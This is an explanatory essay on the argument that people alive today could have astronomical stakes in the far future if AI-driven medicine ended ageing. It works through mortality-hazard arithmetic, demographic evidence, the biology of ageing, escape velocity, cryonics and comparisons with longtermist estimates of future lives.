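# Radical life extension and astronomical stakes for people alive today

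## What is the argument that people alive today have astronomical stakes?

Radical life extension means lengthening healthy human life to centuries or more, by stopping or reversing ageing or by other means. No treatment available today does this. Moral philosophers are interested in radical life extension because it bears on an old dispute about how much the distant future should count in present decisions. The question has become more pressing because artificial intelligence might bring it about sooner than medicine alone would.

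Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects that it could enormously speed up biology and medicine, leading to cures for all diseases and therapies that return old people to youthful health. He also thinks it might kill everyone. If it did not, and the therapies came soon enough, some people alive today might live for thousands of years or far longer. Nearly all of their lives would be ahead of them, so a decision about AI this decade would matter to them mainly through its effect on those later millennia.

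Step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. An aligned superintelligence, one that reliably acts in line with human interests, could end ageing.
2. It could do so while some people now living are still alive.
3. Those people would then live for millennia or longer.
4. What matters in survival would hold over all that time. (What matters in survival is the relation to a future person that gives you reason to care about that person's life as your own.)
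5. Those years would be worth having.
6. So, on a view that counts only existing people, most of what is at stake lies in the far future.

The argument does not require its premises to be likely, because it concerns expected value, which is the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability. Bostrom puts the average remaining life expectancy of people today, without superintelligence, at about 40 years. A 1% chance of 10,000 further years adds about 100 years to that expectation, more than the 40 they could otherwise expect. Gustafsson and Kosonen defend a version of the argument in *Prudential Longtermism* and explicitly do not claim that any form of life extension is likely to work. They do need to assume, though the six steps do not state it, that present choices affect whether people get the extra years or how good those years are. Otherwise, the extra years would give nobody a stake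 in today's decisions.

Steps 1 and 2 depend on whether medicine will ever overcome ageing, and whether it will do so in time for anyone now alive. Step 3 depends on the mortality hazard, the chance of dying in a given year. At a constant hazard *m*, life expectancy is about 1/*m* years, so accidents and violence would limit the life expectancy even of a person who never ages. Step 4 depends on a question about personal identity, namely whether someone thousands of years from now who developed from you, but may remember nothing of your present life, would be you in the way that matters. Step 5 fails, or weakens, if the thousandth year of a life is worth much less than the fiftieth. Step 6 depends on whether the calculation is correct. A further question is whether the stakes for people alive today are as large as those that other philosophers find in future generations.

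Even if all six steps hold, people would still have to decide how much risk from AI the prospect could justify, how long to wait for safer systems, and what should lengthen or shorten the wait. They could also disagree about whether concern for the living leads to the same AI priorities as concern for future generations, and whether anyone may take such a risk on behalf of everyone.

### Whose interests count

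On a person-affecting view, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. If a couple could have a happy child without affecting anyone else's well-being, the outcome with the child is better only if existing is better for the child than never existing. Philosophers disagree about that. Gustafsson and Kosonen list Bernard Williams, Derek Parfit and John Broome among those who argue that existence cannot be better for a person than non-existence, and Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz among those who argue that it can. People drawn to person-affecting views usually think it cannot, so they don't think having the child makes the world better.

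An impersonal view also counts the value of lives that may or may not come into existence. On such a view, settling an empty, habitable planet with a million people who would live happily there is a large gain even if no existing person benefits. The best-known impersonal view is total utilitarianism, on which the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being.

A present-person view is a person-affecting view that counts only the interests of people who already exist. Suppose a dam will burst in 150 years unless engineers strengthen it now, and that the same people will live below it either way. Someone with a broader person-affecting view can count strengthening the dam as an improvement because it is better for those people. On a present-person view, their drowning carries no weight because none of them has been born yet.

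### Why the far future seemed to drop out

Longtermism is the view that the expected value of what we do now depends mainly on its effects in the far future, which philosophers often take to begin about a hundred years from now. The total utilitarian argument for it is that the future might hold an enormous number of people, and even a small chance of affecting that many lives outweighs our effects on the next few decades.

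The case does not carry over to person-affecting views, as the dam example shows. The assumption that the same people will live below the dam either way is almost certainly false. Who comes to exist depends on which sperm meets which egg, and almost anything a society does on a large scale changes when people conceive. If the engineers go ahead, workers move into the valley, couples meet who would never have met, and other couples conceive a week later. After enough generations, the two policies lead to entirely different populations. Someone who drowns in the flood would never have been born if the engineers had done their job, so if their life was worth living, neglecting the dam was not worse for them.

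In a footnote to *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) concluded that our present acts typically don't make future people better or worse off, but instead affect which people will exist. His one exception was foetuses and fertilised eggs, and Gustafsson and Kosonen allow that people who will exist very soon might be another. In practice, then, a person-affecting view is close to a present-person view.

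Only the people alive today are left to consider, and it seemed safe to assume that none of them would live to see the far future. If so, nothing we do can make the far future better or worse for anyone who counts, and longtermism fails.

Gustafsson and Kosonen mention ways the far future could matter even if no one alive today lives to see it. On an asymmetrical view, creating happy people does not improve the world but creating miserable ones makes it worse, so the prospect of vast future suffering could still outweigh other concerns. Samuel Scheffler has suggested that, for many people, the value of what they do now depends on later generations carrying it on. If he is right, the far future affects the well-being of living people who will never see it, although Scheffler denies that this gives them reasons of self-interest. Gustafsson and Kosonen set this possibility aside and respond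 more directly. They accept the point about who will exist but challenge the assumption that everyone alive today will be dead by then.

### How the idea developed

Bostrom's 2003 paper was mostly about what is lost by delaying space settlement. He estimated how many potential lives go unlived for every year in which humanity fails to settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed about 10¹³ stars, computers powered by each star that could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and 10¹⁷ operations a second to simulate one human brain. This gave a loss of about 10³⁸ potential lives per century of delay, or some 10²⁹ per second. Counting only biological humans, at ten billion per star, the loss was still more than 10¹³ lives per second.

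Bostrom concluded from such numbers that utilitarians should want technology to advance as safely as possible, rather than as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would reduce the total only slightly, while an existential catastrophe, which would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently cripple its potential, would eliminate nearly all of it. He claimed that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

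A short calculation gives the same order of magnitude. Suppose a settled supercluster would produce equal value in each of *T* years, and let *p* be the chance that humanity settles it. The expected value is *pT* without delay, and (*p* + 0.01)(*T* − *d*) if a delay of *d* years raises the chance by one percentage point. The two are equal when *d* = 0.01*T*/(*p* + 0.01). Since *p* + 0.01 cannot exceed 1, this break-even delay is at least 0.01*T*, or 10 million years if *T* is a billion years.

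Bostrom then asked what a utilitarian with person-affecting commitments should do. If no living person will live long enough to enjoy much of the cosmos, extinction is bad only because of the years of life it takes from people alive at the time. He estimated this loss at an average of 40 years for each of some six billion people, or 240 billion years in total, and placed a disaster of this size in the same broad range as poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing existential risk would then be very important, but it would not override everything else.

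But he doubted that people alive today could be so sure of dying after a normal lifespan. Machine intelligence might transform the world within their natural lifetimes, or control over the body at the molecular scale might let doctors halt and reverse ageing. He argued that technological forecasts have too poor a record to justify confidence that these breakthroughs will happen or that they won't, and he thought it unreasonable to put their chance below, say, 1%. People might then live for billions of subjective years (years as they experience them), with greatly expanded mental capacities.

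Bostrom considered the objection that resources stop mattering much to people whose basic needs are met. Bill Gates, for example, does not seem to have much higher well-being than many people of modest means. Bostrom answered that advanced technology might convert resources into longer life and greater mental powers, and it is far from clear that the value of those diminishes in the same way. If it does not, a 1% chance of a billion years is worth 10 million years in expectation, compared with the 40 years the person would otherwise lose.

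With stakes this large, a person-affecting utilitarian faces a conflict that a total utilitarian does not. A total utilitarian can wait for safety almost indefinitely, because the people who benefit need not be alive now. On the person-affecting view, people die in each year of waiting, and future lives don't make up for their deaths. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to weigh the risk that people die of old age against the risk that they die in a catastrophe that kills the whole species, and Bostrom thought this should lead her to put more emphasis on speed. His discussion is only about a page and a half long, but it already contains the core of the later argument.

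Bostrom returned to the contrast between the impersonal and person-affecting perspectives in his 2014 book on AI, *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies - Chapter 14* (2020), a reader's digest of the book's strategic chapter, quotes his summary of the impersonal perspective as "the more happy lives created, the better". From that perspective, he judged faster progress in computer hardware undesirable on balance, partly because it would bring machine intelligence sooner and with less understanding of how it works. He argued that the person-affecting perspective favours speed. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, explains that this is because present people are at risk of dying in the next century and advanced technology may save them.

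The guide's writer agreed, but added that the prospect of very long lives is a reason for caution as well as haste. Once there is a reasonable chance that many existing people will get such lives, they have far more to lose from extinction or another catastrophe, so anyone who cares about them should become careful again about trading safety for speed.

Gustafsson and Kosonen named this idea prudential longtermism and defined it precisely. An earlier version of their chapter in the Oxford collection *Essays on Longtermism* circulated as an unpublished manuscript, *Prudential longtermism* (2022). Philosophers use "prudential" to describe what is good for a particular person. Prudential longtermism holds for someone if what we do now affects that person's expected well-being mainly through that person's own far future. In the weak version "mainly" means mostly, and in the strong version it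 means overwhelmingly. The claim could be true of a healthy child but false of her great-grandfather.

It also matters to people who aren't utilitarians. Gustafsson and Kosonen point out that a purely self-interested person would have reason to care most about the far future if prudential longtermism held for them. So would someone who puts family and friends first, if it held for enough of them. Gustafsson and Kosonen discuss medicine against ageing, cryonics (storing a brain or body at very low temperature after legal death, in the hope of revival) and uploading (scanning a brain and running it as a computer simulation). They mention AI briefly near the end, saying that prudential longtermists should be more willing than other longtermists to take existential risks with AI, since fast progress plausibly makes life extension more likely to arrive in time.

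Bostrom's 2026 working paper models how much AI risk people alive today could accept and how long they should wait for superintelligence. He objects to comparing its development with Russian roulette, because not developing it is also dangerous: about 170,000 people die every day. He prefers the comparison with a heart patient who must decide whether, and when, to have a risky operation. Bostrom treats the person-affecting perspective as one of several and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work. He also cautions that the discussion "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations".

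The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, called this single-minded focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier writing about the vast numbers of people in the far future helped found longtermism. The emphasis has changed, but less than it seems, because Bostrom's 2003 paper already had a person-affecting section. That paper also appealed to a much longer life, of billions of subjective years. In 2026 he leaves uploading out of the calculation and uses a life expectancy of about 1,400 years, roughly what people would have if they permanently kept the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old.

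## How long could someone alive today live, and would the cure for ageing come in time?

Even a life of 1,400 years is finite, because a person who has stopped ageing can still die in a car crash, a fire or an epidemic. For life expectancy, ageing means the rise in the yearly chance of dying as people get older. After about 50, that chance grows roughly exponentially, a pattern demographers call the Gompertz law. A complete cure would keep the chance constant, and how long people then lived would depend on how high it was.

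### Death without ageing

If a person's annual risk of death stays constant at *m*, they can expect to live about 1/*m* more years, and their chance of surviving another *n* years is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Gustafsson and Kosonen take *m* from the share of Americans aged 30 to 31 who died in 2019, which was 0.13%. At that constant rate, a person could expect about 770 more years, with a 27% chance of living another 1,000 and about a two-in-a-million chance of living another 10,000. Bostrom starts from healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries, of whom 0.05% to 0.08% die each year, mostly from external causes such as accidents. He uses 0.07%, which gives his estimate of 1,400 years.

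Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues (2026), in *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan*, did the same calculation for Switzerland, where few people die young. If everyone kept the death rate of a Swiss 30-year-old, half would still be alive after 1,759 years. If they kept the rate of a Swiss 8-year-old, the safest age in the Swiss figures, half would still be alive after 10,395 years. The table compares these cases; the other figures are calculated from the hazards with the formula above.

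| Death rate kept for good | Yearly hazard | Average remaining life | Half have died after | Chance of 1,000 more years | Chance of 10,000 more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American aged 30–31 (Gustafsson and Kosonen) | 0.13% | 770 years | 530 years | 27% | 0.0002% |
| Healthy 20–25-year-old, developed countries (Bostrom) | 0.07% | 1,400 years | 990 years | 50% | 0.09% |
| Swiss aged 30 (Efimov and colleagues) | 0.039% | 2,500 years | 1,759 years | 67% | 2% |
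| Swiss aged 8 (Efimov and colleagues) | 0.0067% | 15,000 years | 10,395 years | 94% | 51% |
| Needed for a million-year life | 0.0001% | 1 million years | 690,000 years | 99.9% | 99% |

A Swiss 30-year-old has less than a third of the American's risk of dying, so the same cure would give the Swiss person more than three times as many years. Without ageing, road safety, guns and drug overdoses would matter far more to life expectancy than they do now.

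A life expectancy of a million years requires a yearly risk of death of one in a million. The Swiss 8-year-old, who doesn't drive, drink or go to work, still faces about 67 times that risk. Medicine alone could not close the gap, because the risks from different causes add up. If accidents killed one person in 5,000 each year and violence one in 20,000, life expectancy could not exceed 4,000 years even if doctors cured every disease. Eliminating violence as well would raise that limit only to 5,000 years.

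People can lower some of these risks for themselves, but they can't opt out of a nuclear war. Gustafsson and Kosonen leave wars and global catastrophes out of their 770-year figure. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six risk of human extinction within the next hundred years. Spread evenly, that is about 0.18% a year, more than the American 30-year-old's entire risk. If that extinction risk persisted, it would cut the 770 years to about 320. Even a 1% chance per century of a disaster that kills everyone would hold life expectancy below about 10,000 years, and a life expectancy of a million years would require the chance to be under one in 10,000 per century.

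Bostrom considers his figure conservative, since superintelligence could also reduce deaths from infections, accidents and suicidal depression. He mentions uploading with regular backup copies as a route to far longer lives, though whether a restored copy would be the same person in the way that matters is a separate question. Without something of that kind, today's death rates would allow lives of roughly one to three thousand years. Gaining the 10,000 extra years in the earlier example of a 1% chance would require a death rate 13 times lower than the American one.

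### What the death records show

For most of the twentieth century, life expectancy in developed countries rose by about three years per decade. Death records suggest that this was not the start of an acceleration that might have allowed some people now alive to reach very old ages without any breakthrough.

The demographer Jay Olshansky predicted in 1990 that gains in life expectancy would slow. In 2024 he and his colleagues published *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, which uses "radical" to mean that life expectancy keeps rising by 0.3 years every year, a much more modest change than a thousand-year life. According to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, they compared death rates from 1990 to 2019 in eight of the longest-lived countries, plus Hong Kong and the United States. Gains had slowed everywhere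 except South Korea and Hong Kong, which had made their big improvements late.

Olshansky and colleagues also estimated that, on average across these populations, 5.1% of women and 1.8% of men born recently would reach 100, according to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article on the longevity news site Lifespan.io. Hong Kong had the highest figures, at 12.8% of women and 4.4% of men. Each additional year of life expectancy is also harder to gain. Raising women's life expectancy from 88 to 89 would require cutting deaths from all causes by about 20%, because most people saved from one cause of death at 88 soon die of another. A life expectancy of 110 would require eliminating most of today's major causes of death.

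These figures reflect death rates in particular calendar years, and a bad decade can lower them without shortening the lives of the people who live through it. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) avoids this problem by following people born in the same year. It uses six methods to forecast how long people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries will live. Among people born from 1900 to 1938, average lifespan in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. Had this continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. All six methods instead forecast gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, which is 37% to 52% smaller, and no group born by 2000 was forecast to average 100.

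Past forecasts have underestimated longevity, so Andrade and colleagues tested five of the methods on people born from 1919 to 1938, whose lifespans they could check. Some underestimated those lifespans, but by less than the slowdown the methods now forecast. When the researchers doubled the predicted improvement in death rates, the slowdown remained.

Their explanation of the slowdown matters more here than their forecast. In Switzerland, 54% of the slowdown comes from children under five, and 70% from everyone under 20. Few young children in rich countries now die, so medicine cannot repeat the gains it made by saving them. That is a reason to expect smaller gains from existing kinds of medicine, but it has little bearing on what a drug that slowed ageing would do, since nobody in the data took one.

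In the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health interview *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024), the biologist William Mair agreed that medicine did not slow human ageing between 1990 and 2019, but added that no one had put any strategy for doing so into practice. Past records cannot show whether the limit will hold. Olshansky and colleagues wrote that their limits "are not brick walls for longevity". *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* describes a precedent. In the 1960s, many experts thought death rates had little further to fall once doctors had nearly eradicated infectious diseases, but better prevention and treatment of heart disease proved them wrong.

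The two camps disagree less than their main claims suggest. Without treatments that act on ageing itself, people alive today will die at about the ages their doctors expect. The argument for astronomical stakes depends on a breakthrough, because existing trends would not be enough even if they continued.

### Is there a fixed limit?

Jeanne Calment died in 1997 at 122, and nobody has broken her record. The geneticist Jan Vijg and colleagues argued in 2016 that humans had reached a natural limit to lifespan. *Limits to lifespan growth* puts the limit at around 125 years, based on recent survival curves of Swedish and Japanese women.

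McCarthy and Wang (2023), in *Mortality postponement and compression at older ages in human cohorts*, offered a different explanation for the unbroken record, which is that the people who might break it are still too young. They fitted the Gompertz law to people born in the same year in 19 countries to see how death rates at the oldest ages changed from one birth year to the next. If lifespans are near a ceiling, better survival at 60 should lead to a steeper rise in death rates afterwards, so that deaths bunch up below the ceiling, which demographers call compression. If there is no ceiling nearby, deaths should move to later ages, which is called postponement. Compression has been the usual pattern in history, but McCarthy and Wang found unprecedented postponement among people born between about 1900 and 1950. Records may rise when these people reach extreme old age.

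Other researchers doubt that the death rate keeps rising after about age 105 or 110. *Modelling the age distribution of longevity leaders* explains that if it levels off, human lifespan has no mathematical maximum. But the studies McCarthy and Wang draw on put the plateau at about a one-in-two chance of dying each year, which gives a 110-year-old about one chance in a trillion of reaching 150. Even without a fixed limit, then, it is possible that nobody will ever reach 150. The dispute therefore hardly affects the case for living thousands of years, which depends on whether someone can lower the death rate. The evidence on that comes from biology.

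### What biologists can do to ageing

Researchers have extended the lives of nematode worms tenfold and of mice by 50%, according to Han and de Magalhães (2026) in *The ethics case for longevity science*. Worms, flies and mice that eat 20% to 30% fewer calories also live longer and develop age-related diseases later. Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, reported that the drug rapamycin extends animals' lives too, and argued that humans have no fixed maximum lifespan either. In his view, they only seem to have one because doctors treat their diseases one at a time and don't treat ageing itself.

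The record gains in lifespan shrink as the animals get larger and longer-lived. A 50% gain would extend a human life of 80 years to 120, about the age Calment reached. The worms that lived ten times as long and the mice that lived 50% longer also carried their mutations from conception, whereas a treatment for people alive today has to work on adults. The demographer Eileen Crimmins has warned that interventions might have to begin at a very young age. Gustafsson and Kosonen cite her and conclude that anyone old enough to read their chapter may be too old to benefit.

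Partial cellular reprogramming would answer that worry if it worked. Scientists can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic one by switching on a few genes. In partial reprogramming they stop early, hoping to make the cell younger while it remains a skin cell or a nerve cell. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, an essay in favour of longer lives, reports that the technique has lengthened the remaining lives of animals that were already old. But a cell that goes back too far loses its identity and can start a tumour. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, co-written by A. M. Shorrocks, who works on the biology of cancer cells, doubts that any of the leading proposals, including reprogramming, would let people live as long as they like. It argues that the body is so integrated that it is exceedingly hard to inhibit ageing without serious side effects.

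There is little evidence from humans. Mair said in 2024 that trials of restricted feeding and intermittent fasting were under way but had produced no definitive data. Following hundreds of people over their whole lives is impractical, so researchers estimate a person's "biological age" and look for treatments that slow its rise. Nobody has shown that a better score on such a measure means extra decades of life. Efimov and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that actual longevity therapies had yet to appear.

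Efimov and colleagues asked how long people would live with a partial cure for ageing, one that eliminated every cause except somatic mutations, the random changes to DNA that build up in the body's cells. Mutations kill cells at a steady rate, which the team estimates at about 0.24% a year for neurons. At that rate, a brain loses about a fifth of its neurons in a century. They assumed that an organ fails when its cells fall below a critical share, and that a person dies when any vital organ fails.

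The results differed between organs. Liver cells replace themselves, so a liver would last more than 37,000 years. Neurons and heart muscle cells mostly don't, and mutations in neurons alone cut median lifespan from 1,759 years to 194. With the brain, heart, liver and lungs all included, the median was 156 years, or between 146 and 194 depending on how closely the organs' failures are linked.

That is about twice today's median lifespan in Switzerland, and less than a tenth of the lifespan people would have if their risk of death stayed at a 30-year-old's level. The model is rough. The chance that a given mutation kills the cell is the hardest number to estimate, and Efimov and colleagues chose a value near the high end of the plausible range, which shortens the predicted lives. Nobody can test the model directly, because no animal ages through mutations alone. But the main conclusion does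 not depend on the exact figure. Ageing involves many processes, and a therapy that stops most of them may still leave people dying at 150.

### Escape velocity

Therapies don't have to cure ageing completely if new ones keep arriving. Suppose a woman of 60 can expect 25 more years. If the treatments of the next decade add 12 years to that, then at 70 she can expect 27 more, and if the following decade does the same, at 80 she can expect 29. Her remaining life expectancy grows as she gets older because therapies are adding more than a year of life expectancy per year, a threshold called longevity escape velocity. The therapies would prevent only deaths from ageing, so her remaining life expectancy would stop growing once it reached the limit set by accidents and disasters.

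The biologist Aubrey de Grey popularised the idea. In *Escape Velocity* (2004), he discussed a radio debate between the biologist David Sinclair, who expected medicine to extend human life by perhaps 30% at most, and the bioethicist Leon Kass, who feared it would extend life much further. De Grey opposed Kass's conservatism but agreed with his scientific prediction, because a modest success often leads to advances far beyond what anyone expected.

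The ceiling that Efimov and colleagues calculated is less of an obstacle to this argument than they suggest when they say their estimates fall well short of escape velocity. It applies to one fixed set of therapies. A 40-year-old who received that set could expect to live for about another century, during which biologists might learn to replace neurons. (Whether someone with mostly new neurons would still be the same person in the way that matters is, again, a separate question.)

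The weak point of the escape velocity argument is the speed it requires. Life expectancy rose by at most 0.3 years per year in the twentieth century, and much of that came from saving children. Escape velocity needs more than three times that rate, sustained for decades, among people who are already old. Olshansky compares treating the diseases of old age to Whac-a-Mole, because the longer people live, the more diseases appear and the faster they come. If he is right about ageing as a whole, each round of therapies will face a harder problem than the last. De Grey's argument requires research to speed up at least as quickly as the problems get harder, and the animal results don't settle whether it will. The German article *Ethics of a long life* objects to de Grey's claim that the first people to live 1,000 years are already alive, calling such upheavals unachievable in the short and medium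 term and a distraction from practical work on healthy old age.

In 2000 the biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky that the first person to reach 150 had already been born. They agree that Austad can win only if there is a breakthrough in the biology of ageing, probably by the middle of this century. Austad said in 2024 that Olshansky's new figures changed nothing about the bet.

### Would AI shorten the wait?

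Austad's deadline is about 25 years away, and ordinary research might well miss it. The claim that advanced AI would change the forecast assumes that more and better scientific thinking would greatly speed up biological research.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known case in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which Bostrom cites. Amodei predicted that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He thought this might double human lifespan to about 150, pointing out that life expectancy had nearly doubled in the twentieth century. People might then reach escape velocity, though he allowed that biology might not permit it. The comparison with the twentieth century is the weakest part of his case, because that gain came largely from keeping children alive. Another doubling would require keeping 100-year-olds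 alive, which no one has done on any scale.

Bostrom goes further in his 2026 paper, since superintelligence would outdo the systems Amodei had in mind. But he thinks that just before superintelligence, death rates probably wouldn't fall fast. Near-superintelligent systems might discover new drugs, but treatments have to pass long clinical trials and then reach enough people to matter globally. Han and de Magalhães take a similar view of longevity research in general. They expect gradual progress and think a single breakthrough that ends ageing is highly unlikely, because the body is complex and trials take a long time.

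Amodei argued that much of the slowness of clinical trials comes from testing drugs that barely work, and he is partly right. Suppose a trial gave 5,000 older people a new therapy and 5,000 a placebo, in a population where 2% would normally die each year. If the therapy halved the death rate, about 150 people in the treated group would have died after three years, compared with nearly 300 in the placebo group. That difference would be clear, so a therapy that powerful would need years of testing, but not decades.

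Such a trial would show that the therapy works for three years. It couldn't show that people who take it will be healthy at 300, or detect a side effect that takes 40 years to appear. A 75-year-old might reasonably accept that risk, since without the therapy they would be dead long before then. Regulators might take longer to approve it, especially for healthy 30-year-olds, who have the most to lose from a hidden side effect and the least need to hurry.

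The treatment would then have to be manufactured. A pill that is cheap to make could spread across the world within years, even if it was expensive to discover. A treatment tailored to each patient, such as replacement tissue grown from the patient's own cells, would need clinics and trained staff that most countries don't have. Superintelligence might help provide them, but factories and hospitals take time to build even with perfect plans.

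Bostrom's basic model has no such lag, so death rates drop as soon as superintelligence launches successfully. This simplification makes the calculation clearer, but it overstates the benefits for people near the end of life. About 62 million people die every year. If the therapies took ten years to reach everyone, more than 600 million people would die in the meantime, around one in thirteen of those now alive. How such delays should affect the timing of superintelligence depends on assumptions about risk, which are included in the models of the best waiting time.

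### Who would still be alive

Roughly half the world's population is under 31. If a cure reached everyone in 2050, most of them would still be alive, but very few of today's 80-year-olds would be. The benefit would also depend on a person's age at treatment, especially if the therapy stopped ageing without reversing it. If treatment froze death rates at the level of a 30-year-old, the Swiss figures give a median of 1,759 more years. If it froze them at the level of a 110-year-old, Efimov and colleagues calculate a median of one year. An 80-year-old with a 5% yearly risk of dying would live about 20 more years on average if ageing stopped, which might be long enough for a second therapy to arrive. Only rejuvenation, which Bostrom assumes, would give an 80-year-old the same prospects as a young adult.

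Bostrom points out that people in poorer countries tend to have less time to wait for the therapy, even though their populations are younger. Life expectancy at birth in the richest countries can exceed that in the poorest by more than 25 years, and the difference in age narrows the gap in remaining years but does not close it. People in poor countries would probably also receive the therapy later, unless governments or companies made a special effort.

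The same holds within countries. According to the Lifespan.io article, women in the top 1% of earners in the United States in 2014 could expect to live to 89, about 10 years longer than women in the bottom 1%, and men to 87, almost 15 years longer than men in the bottom 1%. These gaps exist even though most of the treatments involved are old. If a therapy added a thousand years of life but reached the poor a decade late, those who died in that decade would miss nearly all of its benefit. An average over "people alive today" is therefore misleading, because a Swiss teenager has a much higher chance of a very long life than a 60-year-old farmer in Chad.

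### Cryonics as a way to wait

People who expect to die before the cure arrives have one other option, cryonics. Cryonics companies usually vitrify the brain or body, which means hardening the water in the tissue like glass so that ice crystals don't damage the cells, and then keep it cold with liquid nitrogen. If later doctors could revive and repair the brain, the patient would not need the cure to come within a natural lifespan.

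No one has revived a cryonically stored person, and scientists disagree about whether it is possible. One team claims to have made progress in preserving long-term memory in worms after storage, which is encouraging but far from showing that the same can be done for a human brain. Gustafsson and Kosonen think cryonics might preserve people until better methods exist, but the limits on a long life would be the same after revival. A revived brain could still be destroyed in an accident, and the yearly risk of that would have to be no more than one in a million for the patient to expect to live a million years. The storage also has to survive bankruptcies, power struggles and wars for however many decades or centuries the cure takes.

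## Are the stakes for the living as large as the ones longtermists count?

Most of what someone stands to gain or lose can lie in the far future even if they doubt that a cure for ageing will come in time. Gustafsson and Kosonen calculated how probable the cure has to be for this to hold.

### How probable the cure has to be

They count the next 100 years as the near term and everything later as the far future. Prudential longtermism is about how much our acts influence a person's expected well-being, which nobody can measure directly, so they count expected years of life instead. By this measure, the weak version holds if someone can expect more years of life after the next century than during it. The strong version holds if that person can expect at least 10,000 times as many, a figure they admit is somewhat arbitrary. They also assume that a year in the far future is neither far better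 nor far worse than a year now.

Take an American aged 30, who can expect about 50 more years without new technology. Let *q* be the probability that this person successfully uses a therapy that stops ageing, and let *p* be their yearly chance of dying if they do, which stays at 0.13%. With the therapy, they can expect 93.7 years of life within the next century and about 770 in total, which leaves about 675 beyond it. The weak version holds if

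(1/*p* − 93.7)*q* > 93.7*q* + 50(1 − *q*).

The left side is the expected number of years of life after the next century, all of which depend on the therapy. The right side is the expected number during the next century, which is 93.7 if the therapy works and 50 if it doesn't. The inequality simplifies to roughly 632*q* > 50, so *q* must be greater than about 8%.

The threshold depends heavily on the death rate. It is about 4% with Bostrom's rate of 0.07% and about 2% with the Swiss 30-year-old's rate. Adding Ord's extinction risk to the American rate raises it to about 25%. An 80-year-old with ten years left would need less than 2%, because there is so little ordinary life to outweigh. But *q* includes the chance of living long enough to get the therapy, and that chance is much smaller at 80.

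Years of life are only a stand-in for influence, and the two can differ. The 8% figure describes what a person would lose by dying today. An act that raises *q* by one percentage point, for example by speeding up research, adds about 6.8 expected years after the next century and only 0.4 within it. That ratio of about 15 to 1 is the same whether *q* starts at 1% or at 50%, so nearly all the benefit of making the cure more likely lies in the far future, even for someone who thinks the cure very unlikely. But an act that makes next year more pleasant may have no far-future effect.

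People can put off most planning for a very long life, because they will find out within an ordinary lifetime whether the cure has arrived. The exceptions are acts that affect whether they live to see it, since nobody can undo a fatal accident or human extinction. The prospect of a very long life therefore gives people reason to stay alive and to care about how soon and how safely the cure comes, but it offers them little guidance about anything else.

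### Why ending ageing is not enough for the strong version

Even if the therapy were certain to work, the American could expect only about seven times as many years after the next century as during it. The strong version requires 10,000 times as many, and so a life expectancy of about a million years, far longer than today's death rates allow.

Uncertainty about the therapy further raises the number of years required. If *q* is 10%, the person can expect about 55 years in the near term, so they need 550,000 expected years after that. Those later years come only if the therapy works, so a successful therapy would have to give them about 5.5 million. If *q* is 1%, it would have to give them about 50 million.

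Gustafsson and Kosonen base their case for the strong version on uploading. They also describe a biological variant, in which a detailed scan of someone's brain is used to build a new human being with the same psychology. Either technology could make many copies, and each copy could make more. If every copy preserves what matters in the original person's survival, and well-being adds up across copies (philosophers dispute both claims), the total can grow enormously even though each copy still faces accidents. Cryonics or an end to ageing might keep people alive until someone invents uploading. Gustafsson and Kosonen conclude that the strong version holds for some people alive today, even if uploading is unlikely to work.

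### The totals side by side

The best-known estimates of what longtermists think is at stake come from *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. They argue that, in the most important decisions facing people today, the best options are those that do most for the far future. Their scenarios come from Toby Newberry. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts a million years, like a typical mammal species, with ten billion lives per century, there will be 10¹⁴ future lives. If biological humans settle the solar system, there will be 10²⁷, and if digital minds fill the Milky Way, there will be 10⁴⁵.

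Greaves and MacAskill then use three estimates of the expected number of future lives. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, which they consider a minimum for any reasonable view, because even a tiny chance of a galactic civilisation makes the expected number far higher. For example, a 0.01% chance that biological humans settle the Milky Way would contribute 10³² lives. Their low estimate of 10¹⁸ corresponds to one chance in a billion of settling the solar system, with no chance of anything larger. Their restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ leaves out space settlement and digital minds. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, another way to reach 10¹⁴ is to assume a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years on Earth, at ten billion lives per century.

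Neither paper compares these numbers with the stakes for living people, so the table gives a rough calculation from their figures and Bostrom's. It assumes 8.2 billion people alive today and 75 years for each future life.

| Total | Life-years | Years for each person alive today |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive lives out an ordinary lifespan | 3 × 10¹¹ | 40 |
| Everyone alive lives 1,400 years | 10¹³ | 1,400 |
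| Everyone alive lives a million years | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 1 million |
| Greaves and MacAskill, restricted estimate | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 900,000 |
| Greaves and MacAskill, low estimate | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 9 billion |
| Greaves and MacAskill, main estimate | 8 × 10²⁵ | 9 quadrillion |

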